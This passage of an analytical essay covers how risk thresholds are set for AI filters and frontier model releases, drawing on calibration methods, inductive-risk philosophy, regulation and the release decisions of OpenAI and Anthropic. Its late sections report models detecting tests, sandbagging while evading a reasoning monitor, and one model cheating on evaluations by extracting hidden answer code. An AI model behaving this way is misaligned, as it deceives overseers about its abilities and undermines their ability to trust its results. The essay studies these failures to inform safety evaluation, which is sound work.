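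Another obstacle is the labour and computing power that proofs require. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the work, and there is some support for this. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, settled 3,108 problems, and its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. This shows that AI can help to build verifiers, but not that verifiers can handle networks the size of a modern chatbot.

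However, the framework doesn't always require anyone to verify the network. If an AI system translates a program into another programming language, a verifier can check that the new program does the same thing as the old one, regardless of what produced it. This works when the output is precise, such as code, but it helps much less with advice to a patient, because the specification and world model are much harder to write.

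A proof applies to a mathematical model of a machine, and the physical machine may differ from it. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues propose verifying the hardware too, starting with simple sensors and chips that reveal tampering. They acknowledge that even a complete model of physics would leave gaps. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure.

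### Using data to decide where a proof applies

The shield's proof applies to a dry floor, so someone has to specify which floors count as dry. A system's operational design domain is the full set of conditions in which it is meant to work. Experts usually write it by hand, but they may not know how conditions such as speed, altitude and weather combine in practice. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives the domain from records of past operation.

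Christensen and colleagues' method gives every possible state a score between 0 and 1 for how well the records support it. Each recorded state contributes a value that follows a bell curve centred on that state. The method subtracts each contribution from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts the product from 1 to get the score. For example, if two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the domain if its score reaches a threshold, which is calibrated on held-out records by conformal prediction. The user sets the tolerated rate of wrongly excluding normal states, such as 10%.

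They tested the method on two experimental collision-avoidance systems whose true operating range they knew, using about 622,000 recorded states for the vertical system and 386,000 for the horizontal one. With the 10% limit, more than 99% of the test states that the method accepted were inside the true range. But it accepted only 59% of the test states inside the range for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% limit applies when states occur as often as they do in the records, and many of the test states came from parts of the range that the records barely covered, so these low acceptance rates don't break the limit.

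If a proof applied only inside such a domain, the aircraft would have to switch to a backup system whenever it entered an unfamiliar but acceptable state. The calibration limits only these false alarms, not the more dangerous error of accepting a state in which the proof's assumptions fail. Christensen and colleagues warn that unsafe conditions remain in the domain if they appear in the records as normal operation, and that their method isn't sufficient evidence for certifying a system.

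Users can reduce this error by supplying examples of states that should be outside the domain. When Christensen and colleagues removed one region from the vertical system's domain, the method still accepted 4.2% of new test states from that region. After they added examples from the region, labelled as outside, it accepted 0.55%. The correction works only around the supplied examples, so it doesn't protect against unsafe regions that nobody has identified.

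## Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

The user chose the 10% limit on wrongly excluded states in Christensen and colleagues' method, and the operator chose the 1% limit on misses in the chatbot example. Neither number came from the data, so a sceptic can argue that calibration only replaces a guess about the threshold λ with a guess about the tolerance α.

### Does calibration only move the guess?

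The sceptic argues that every method of setting a threshold needs a tolerance, and that data on scores and errors can't show which error rate is acceptable. If so, someone still has to judge which rate to accept, however much data the operator collects.

Every method needs some judgement about how bad the errors are, even if nobody states it as a tolerance. An operator can choose the λ that makes the fewest mistakes without setting a tolerance. On the fifteen invented requests, the minimum is three mistakes, and thresholds of 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50 all achieve it. At 0.80 the mistakes are three misses, while at 0.50 they are one miss and two false alarms. An operator who only counts mistakes has to treat these results as equally good, and so judges a miss to be no worse than a false alarm. A proof that covers every case doesn't need an error rate either, but someone has to write the specification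 and decide that ruling out every violation is worth the extra false alarms.

The claim about data is better supported. The scores show that lowering λ from 0.50 to 0.30 stops one more harmful request and blocks two more harmless ones, but not whether the exchange is worthwhile. Other data can help. An operator could investigate how many missed requests led to an injury, or ask blocked users how the delay affected them, but someone would still have to weigh one group's injuries against another group's inconvenience. The British police chiefs knew how many potential matches they had lost by using the higher threshold. Even with a full count of the false matches it prevented, they would have had to decide how many leads justify investigating one innocent person.

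A judgement therefore remains, but it may be a better one than a guess at λ.

### What a declared tolerance adds

Prinster and colleagues distinguish between declaring an outcome, such as harm in at most 5% of cases, and giving a program an instruction, such as a penalty weight of 0.3. A penalty weight has no meaning outside the program, so the user has to find out by trial and error how much harm it leads to. Conformal policy control works out the setting from the declared outcome instead.

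People can discuss a declared tolerance, such as a 1% limit on misses, and its meaning stays the same even if a model update requires a different λ. An outsider with enough labelled cases can also check whether the system meets it. Prinster and colleagues credit an earlier family of methods, Seldonian algorithms, with the same aim. The user of a Seldonian algorithm states a limit on harm, and the algorithm returns a solution only if it has enough evidence that the solution will stay within the limit.

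But a tolerance can be easy to understand and still badly chosen. The tolerances of 20% and 60% in Prinster and colleagues' experiments would be far too high for a filter on weapons instructions. A company can also set the tolerance at whatever error rate its current system achieves and present that as its safety limit.

Strict tolerances are also hard to check. If a company declares a limit of one miss in a million, outsiders can understand the claim but can't realistically test it, because they would need about 3 million harmful requests.

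Even a confirmed error rate doesn't measure how much harm results. If a system receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, a 1% miss rate lets through ten of them a day, or about 3,650 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people do with the answers.

The operator should also fix the tolerance α before calibrating. An operator who tries several values on the same data and keeps the one with the most convenient λ loses the guarantee, because it holds only if α does not depend on the data. Exploring the trade-off on separate data first is safer.

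### Deriving a threshold from costs

An operator who can compare the costs of the two errors can calculate a threshold without choosing an error rate. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_M the cost of a miss and C_FA the cost of a false alarm, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the request is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) · C_FA. The expected cost of allowing it is p · C_M. The operator should block when

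p · C_M ≥ (1 − p) · C_FA, which means p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should block every request with at least a 0.10 probability of harm. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01.

This applies the Bayes criterion, which recommends the action with the highest expected value. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. If the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the person should skate. If the soaking were ten times as bad as the skating is good, the person should skate only if the ice were at least ten times as likely to hold as to break.

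The formula also works in reverse, giving the relative weight of the two errors that a threshold implies. In the example from Swets and colleagues, a radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer is treating a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and one who acts at 2% is treating it as 49 times as bad. The table below gives these ratios for the bell-curve illustration, when one request in a thousand is harmful.

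| Cost of a miss, measured in false alarms | Block when the probability of harm is at least | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 39% | 0.01% |
| 9 | 10% | 21% | 0.07% |
| 99 | 1% | 8% | 0.5% |
| About 3,700 | 0.027% | 1% | 4.7% |

The 1% tolerance therefore makes sense only if letting one harmful request through is about as bad as blocking 3,700 harmless ones. That may be reasonable for instructions on making a nerve agent, but hardly for insults. If ten requests in a thousand were harmful instead of one, the same tolerance would imply a ratio of about 365 to one. An operator who finds the ratio absurd should reconsider the tolerance or set different tolerances for different kinds of harm.

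The formula needs accurate probabilities, and many systems, such as the overconfident language-model judges, don't produce them. Low probabilities are especially hard to check. Among 1,000 requests that each have a 0.01 probability of harm, a reviewer would expect 10 harmful ones, but could easily find anywhere from 4 to 17 by chance.

It also needs agreed costs, but the people affected have different interests. A false alarm harms the blocked user, while a miss may harm a stranger. Since complaints come mostly from blocked users, an operator that sets the costs alone is likely to put C_M too low. Some people would also deny that any number of small annoyances can add up to one serious injury. They may prefer a fixed limit on misses, but as the table shows, any such limit still implies a rate at which misses are traded for false alarms.

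### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science have long debated a more general form of this problem. They call it inductive risk, meaning the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't do their work without judging how much mistakes matter. Part of their job is to accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis. They have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

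Rudner made the same point about statistics, quoting a textbook that lists 5%, 1% and 0.3% as the usual levels for a significance test. According to the textbook, these levels became established without any rigorous justification. The 5% and 10% failure probabilities common in work on calibration are conventions of the same kind. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb test wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves that question.

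Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but he concluded that scientists therefore shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should assign probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is safe doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. The evidence might be strong enough to justify vaccinating the monkeys but not the children, so whether it is strong enough depends on how the vaccine will be used. Jeffrey thought this applied even more to scientific laws, which people rely on for many different decisions.

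A company that sells a classifier is in a similar position to Jeffrey's scientist. It doesn't know whether a customer runs a game for children or a poison-information service, so it should supply accurate probabilities and let the customer choose the cut-off. OpenAI's advice to treat its moderation scores as signals for the developer's own policy fits this view. Amazon's 80% default for face matching shows the danger of the company choosing the cut-off, because the same setting was used for both harmless purposes and searches of arrest photographs.

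Rudner had already considered the objection that scientists need only report probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so must still decide whether the evidence for it is strong enough. This reply isn't decisive, since a scientist can report how uncertain the estimate is without treating any one figure as settled.

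Douglas (2000), in *Inductive risk and values in science*, makes a stronger case against a clean separation. Using examples from studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, she argues that the consequences of error matter within the research itself, before anyone accepts a conclusion. The same is true of calibration, because reviewers who label doubtful requests as harmful will usually produce a lower λ than reviewers who give users the benefit of the doubt, even with the same classifier and α. Whoever later chooses the tolerance relies on the reviewers' labelling decisions, often without knowing about them.

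In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Part of her case concerns the form in which advisers must communicate their results. A company's engineers face a similar constraint when they summarise thousands of test results on one slide. If they call a filter "reliable" on that slide, they have chosen a cut-off for reliability, even if they didn't mean to.

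Jeffrey's division of labour is still a good guide for an organisation. Engineers can report the miss and false-alarm rates at different thresholds, and someone accountable for the consequences can choose the threshold. But the engineers should also report their own choices about labels, which losses to count, and δ. Rudner warned that making such choices unconsciously leaves part of the method "scientifically out of control".

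### How aviation and the UK set limits

Other industries have had to agree on tolerances in public. Under US and European guidance for large aircraft, each catastrophic failure should have a probability of at most about one in a billion per flight hour. The regulators started from the accident record. Older airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives one in a billion.

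Regulators started from the accident record, but deciding that new aircraft should be at least as safe as old ones was a judgement, and the figure of 100 was a convenient assumption. The limits are looser for less serious failures. Regulators don't apply numerical limits to software because, as Butler and Finelli argued, nobody can measure failure rates that low in software. They instead require more rigorous development when a software fault could do more damage.

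The UK's limits on risk came out of a dispute over nuclear power. The public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station recommended guidance on tolerable risk, and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, published its proposals in 1988 and revised them in 1992 after public comment. It set the highest tolerable risk of death at about one in 1,000 a year for workers, close to the risk in the most dangerous jobs, and at one in 10,000 a year for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

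Unlike a single tolerance, this rule requires a company that already meets the upper limit to keep making any improvement that is reasonably cheap. A chatbot operator could adopt the same rule by treating 1% as the highest tolerable miss rate and lowering λ further wherever this blocks few additional harmless requests.

Both precedents also limit harm itself rather than the error rate of a component. To compare a 1% miss rate with the UK limits, the operator would have to know how often a missed request leads to a death. No operator has good data on this, but suppose, purely for illustration, that one in 10,000 does. Ten misses a day would then cause about one death every 2.7 years. Spread over five million users, that is a risk of one in 14 million a year, far below the level the regulator calls broadly acceptable. But the victims may not be users, and a single missed request could help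 someone kill many people at once. The UK regulator deals with large accidents separately, and regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than one in 5,000 a year.

### Margins against unknown dangers

The cost formula and the aviation limits both need probabilities, which aren't always available. Jeffrey discusses one alternative, the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax criterion, which chooses the option with the smallest maximum risk. Jeffrey considers it extremely pessimistic. If the probability of harm is unknown and a miss is worse than a false alarm, applying the criterion to each request separately would make the filter block everything.

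Engineers have traditionally used a less extreme precaution, the safety factor. A beam with a safety factor of 1.5 can carry one and a half times the load its designers expect. Critics of safety factors prefer probabilistic design, in which engineers estimate a structure's probability of failure and adjust the design to meet a target for that probability. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that engineers need both. Probabilistic analysis is good for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but in most applications too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure. Engineers still need safety factors for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

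Building codes already combine the two. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, use separate factors for loads and for materials, and aim to set them so that structures reach a target reliability. The factors correspond to λ and the target to α. Vrouwenvelder notes in *Reliability based structural design* that probabilistic analysis should in principle be able to cover every uncertainty, but that engineers still take other precautions, such as designing for robustness.

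Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about the arrival of the European codes, warned that too much emphasis on safety factors hides the real risk of failure. They saw gross errors in design or construction as the greatest danger to the public, and a slightly larger safety factor does little to protect against those. Some safety margins are unknown even to the people who rely on them. The Technical University of Munich's research project *Structural design code of the 21th century* is looking for "hidden safety" in the simplified, cautious models that codes use. Finding it could save material, but a margin that looks redundant may be protecting against something that no model includes.

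Data can be used to estimate how many false alarms a safety margin adds to an AI filter, but choosing the size of the margin takes judgement. In the bell-curve illustration, an operator who wants to keep misses within 1% even if every score falls by half a standard deviation has to calibrate to a miss rate of about 0.24% today, which raises false alarms from 4.7% to 12%. The calibration data come from before any change, so they can't settle whether to prepare for a fall of half a standard deviation or of two.

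A lower λ also helps only against dangers that affect the score. It does nothing about an attack that scores close to zero. For such dangers, the operator needs other precautions, such as limits on what the chatbot can do or human review of a random sample of traffic.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the Act's risk management provisions as of 27 July 2026. Providers must test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A threshold here is a limit on a test result, such as a miss rate of 1%, so it is closer to a tolerance than to λ. Because providers must define the limit in advance, they cannot test a system first and then pick a limit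 it meets.

Article 9 contains no numerical limits. The risk that remains after all precautions must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", and the sentence doesn't specify who judges. Since the provider carries out the risk management, it will normally judge first. The article restricts that judgement by requiring providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. But it doesn't specify how much weight providers may give to the cost of a precaution, a question that the UK's test of gross disproportion is meant to settle.

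Technical standards could set numerical limits on risk, and the Act gives providers an incentive to follow European standards written for it. But risk-management standards usually describe a process. ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level. Limits for particular uses would be more practical than a single figure for every high-risk system, because wrongly rejecting a job application and wrongly identifying a suspect cause different harms.

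The article also doesn't specify how sure a provider must be that a system meets its threshold. Suppose a provider sets a limit of 1% on misses and finds two misses in 200 test cases. The observed rate is 1%, but a true rate of 3% would be consistent with that result. Regulators who want the threshold to be meaningful should therefore also ask for the sample size and the failure probability δ.

Most providers would have had to comply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until the relevant date, Article 9 doesn't oblige providers to set a threshold in advance.

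## How are thresholds set for releasing the most capable AI models?

The AI Act leaves numerical thresholds to the providers of high-risk systems, but it sets one itself for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. If a developer uses more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

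US law has used a figure ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use the same figure to define which models they cover.

### Compute, capability and risk

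These figures are compute thresholds, which are based on how much calculation goes into training a model. Developers can estimate that amount before they start. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 · 10^11 · 1.5 · 10^13 operations, or 9 · 10^24, just under the EU's figure. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 · 10^25 operations and brings it under the stricter rules, although the extra text is unlikely to make the model noticeably more dangerous.

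Training compute is a poor measure of danger for other reasons too. Better training methods produce the same abilities with less compute, and a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large chatbot. Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs, which can matter a great deal when many copies work on one problem for a day or more.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend using compute only as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination. A capability threshold is more closely tied to danger than compute because it concerns what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A risk threshold specifies how much harm, at what probability, is too much. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability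 thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

A risk model, which maps the steps from an ability to a harm, connects a limit on risk to a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. Experts estimate that 50 groups a year attempt one, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of success without AI. The limit then allows AI to double each group's chance, so the developer sets its capability threshold at the level of ability that would double it. But if 500 groups are trying, the same limit allows AI to raise each group's chance by only 10%, and if five are trying, it allows AI to make each group's chance 11 times as high.

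The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody knows the number of groups well. Koessler and colleagues consider AI risk estimates highly unreliable, and warn that a strict limit would encourage companies to produce low estimates. But they also argue that fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk its new model poses. They conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, and that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set them.

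Using a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold is a reasonable compromise, but the result still depends partly on an unreliable risk estimate. Without a risk threshold, though, nobody can explain why a capability threshold is set at one level rather than another. Song and colleagues make better quantitative risk assessment a research priority, partly because it would reduce the need for large safety margins. They also suggest that competing companies could gain from sharing carefully defined risk thresholds.

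### What developers have committed to

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate precautions. Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or something else. The largest developers have mostly chosen capabilities. The table draws on OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as revised in September 2025.

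| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | High and Critical levels of capability | CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons; one for automated AI research | Critical capability levels |
| Examples of numbers | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A sustained doubling of research speed | Alert thresholds on individual tests |
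| Who decides | Leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The company's leadership | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | Safeguards before release and, at Critical, during development | Safeguards and a published assessment of the risk | A plan to reduce the risk and a written safety argument before release |

OpenAI gives a figure for severe harm but doesn't limit the probability of harm on that scale, so the figure isn't a complete risk threshold. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds below its critical capability levels so that testers can detect when a model is approaching a critical level. At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to release it.

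Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new version puts less emphasis on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, a published summary of how the company applied the policy to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models. If a new model is significantly more capable, the company has to explain how that model affects the previous report.

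According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the rewrite also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if safeguards are inadequate, and the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. An overall assessment can consider evidence that a single test leaves out, but an outsider can more easily check whether a company stopped at a fixed threshold than whether it weighed many considerations properly.

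Developers can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it. Under the code, a developer has to define and justify acceptance criteria for each systemic risk. The criteria must include measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level. The developer may go ahead with the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

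The code also requires a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that people might get round. But the code doesn't set the size of the margin or the acceptable level of risk, so the developer chooses both and explains the choices to the EU's AI Office.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

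In July 2026, OpenAI was treating its leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and the views of experts.

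OpenAI took precautions before it had decided whether Astra met the Critical threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the threshold.

Some of the evidence came from automated tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards taking control. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated because Astra remembered published flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 recent flaws.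 Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on real software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, without hints. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It took less than 12 hours to find a way for an ordinary user to gain full control of the operating system.

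Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The test scores and working attacks are measurements, but deciding that they amounted to Critical took judgement, because the definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong their defences must be. OpenAI could have cited Irregular's findings to keep Astra at High. Its stricter reading was safer, since wrongly calling a model Critical delays it and restricts its users, while the opposite mistake could give attackers a dangerous tool.

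OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its framework allows a Critical model to go on sale if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company's leadership decided that Astra's safeguards met this standard, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. In tests with prompts written to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and monitors have to catch the rest. OpenAI had measurements of its safeguards too, but the standard is not numerical, so people had to judge whether the results were good enough.

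### Numbers for biology

For biology, OpenAI compares test scores with what it calls indicative thresholds. Astra often refuses dangerous questions, so its scores could understate its capability. OpenAI therefore also calculates an upper limit by counting every refusal as a success. These are Astra's results on the four tests for the High level.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as successes |
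|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab procedures) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (hands-on lab experience) | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeds three thresholds instead of two if refusals are counted as successes. As a precaution, OpenAI treats the model as High, but says laboratory studies with people could still change that conclusion.

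Most of these thresholds come from experts' scores on the same questions. The TroubleshootingBench threshold, for example, is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. With so few experts, two or three people's scores largely determine the threshold. The comparison with experts is easy to understand, but it doesn't establish how much a model with that score would help a novice build a weapon.

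A model counts as Critical in biology if it can help an expert create a new kind of threat, or complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI used four tests of biological design and found Astra below the threshold on each. It set three of the thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes the task as difficult. On one test, in which the model predicts how small changes to a protein affect the protein's function, Astra scored 0.40. The threshold was 0.60, a figure based on expert judgement.

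### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic's threshold for AI research covers models that could replace its researchers or dramatically accelerate progress.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, according to *Section 2*. It still considered the risk of catastrophe low, but that conclusion depended partly on judgement because the model had reached the top of many of the tests. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its next model had not crossed CB-2, though it found this much less clear. It released the model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, blocks dangerous work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 lifts those restrictions for a few trusted partners.

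In July, Anthropic reached similar conclusions about Claude Opus 5. It treated the model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. It also judged that Opus 5 was about as capable at AI research as Mythos 5 and not close to replacing Anthropic's scientists and engineers. Much of the argument relies on comparison with earlier models. This saves work, but if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it may have repeated the mistake with Opus 5.

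A developer can also keep a model below a threshold by choosing how to train it. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi says the model is weaker at offensive cybersecurity and biology partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training.

Doubling the speed of research is a hard threshold to measure. If AI makes half of a company's research ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Research as a whole is only 1.8 times as fast, so a large improvement on individual tasks can leave the company below the threshold. Progress can also double because the company bought more computers or hired more people, so someone has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI.

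By the time Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it had become less certain of part of its risk assessment. It attributed this to recent incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, which were meant to inform the release decision.

### Why past releases can't calibrate the next one

A developer has far fewer past releases to learn from than the chatbot operator has labelled requests. Suppose ten earlier models caused no catastrophe. Even if those releases were representative of future ones, the risk of catastrophe could still be as high as 26% per release, at 95% confidence.

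Past AI model releases aren't a fair sample of future ones, or exchangeable with them, because each new model is usually more capable than the last. A method calibrated on ten weaker models would have no guarantee for an eleventh that can do something none of them could.

Outcomes also don't reliably show whether a release decision was right. A release without a catastrophe may mean that the model couldn't cause one, that the safeguards worked, or that nobody tried. If the developer holds a model back, nobody learns whether releasing it would have caused a catastrophe. Developers also can't wait for enough catastrophes to calibrate a threshold, because the threshold is meant to prevent them.

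Developers therefore rely on test scores, but a test becomes saturated when models score so well that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI has retired the two cybersecurity tests it used for the High level because they are saturated, and it is considering retiring two of its biology tests for the same reason. Each replacement needs a new threshold, which the developer has to choose with few or no past scores on that test.

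### Models that recognise a test

Test results are also weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but detects 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5% of tests, and running more tests of the same kind won't bring their estimate closer to 5%.

Anthropic's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use, even when it didn't mention this in its reasoning. A model can also deliberately do badly on capability tests, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra could sandbag undetected when instructed to evade the monitors.

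In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A fall of that size would have put Astra's unadjusted score on TroubleshootingBench below the threshold. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

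OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment measured what Astra can do when instructed, so it isn't evidence that Astra hid its abilities in its actual evaluations. But a low score from Astra is less reassuring than one from a model without this skill.

### Three estimates for one model

Models can also score too high by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

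METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tests |

Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. Sol would be below the threshold if cheating counts as failure and above it otherwise. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the question is whether the model can do the work properly. But Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut, and finding a shortcut can take skill too. Leaving out the attempts where Sol cheated avoids that problem, but it removes all the data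 for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR didn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using this indirect evidence was sensible, but a trend is least reliable for models that depart from it, and thresholds matter most for those models.

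### Acting without a reliable measurement

Developers can respond to this uncertainty by acting before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI began to strengthen its controls on Astra 25 days before it decided that the model was Critical. Anthropic had already taken this approach in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with biological weapons, as its *System card* (2025) describes.

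A precautionary trigger needs only a test that can still rule out the danger for a weak model, not an exact measurement. It suits cases where the protective step is manageable and reversible, such as restricting access for a few weeks. But once a test is saturated, it can't rule out the danger for any model, so the developer has to take the protective step every time or rule out the danger by judgement. METR, for example, ruled out the Critical level for Sol even though one of its three estimates was beyond the range of its tests. A company that wants its trigger to limit its discretion should specify in advance what evidence would be enough to rule out a threshold.

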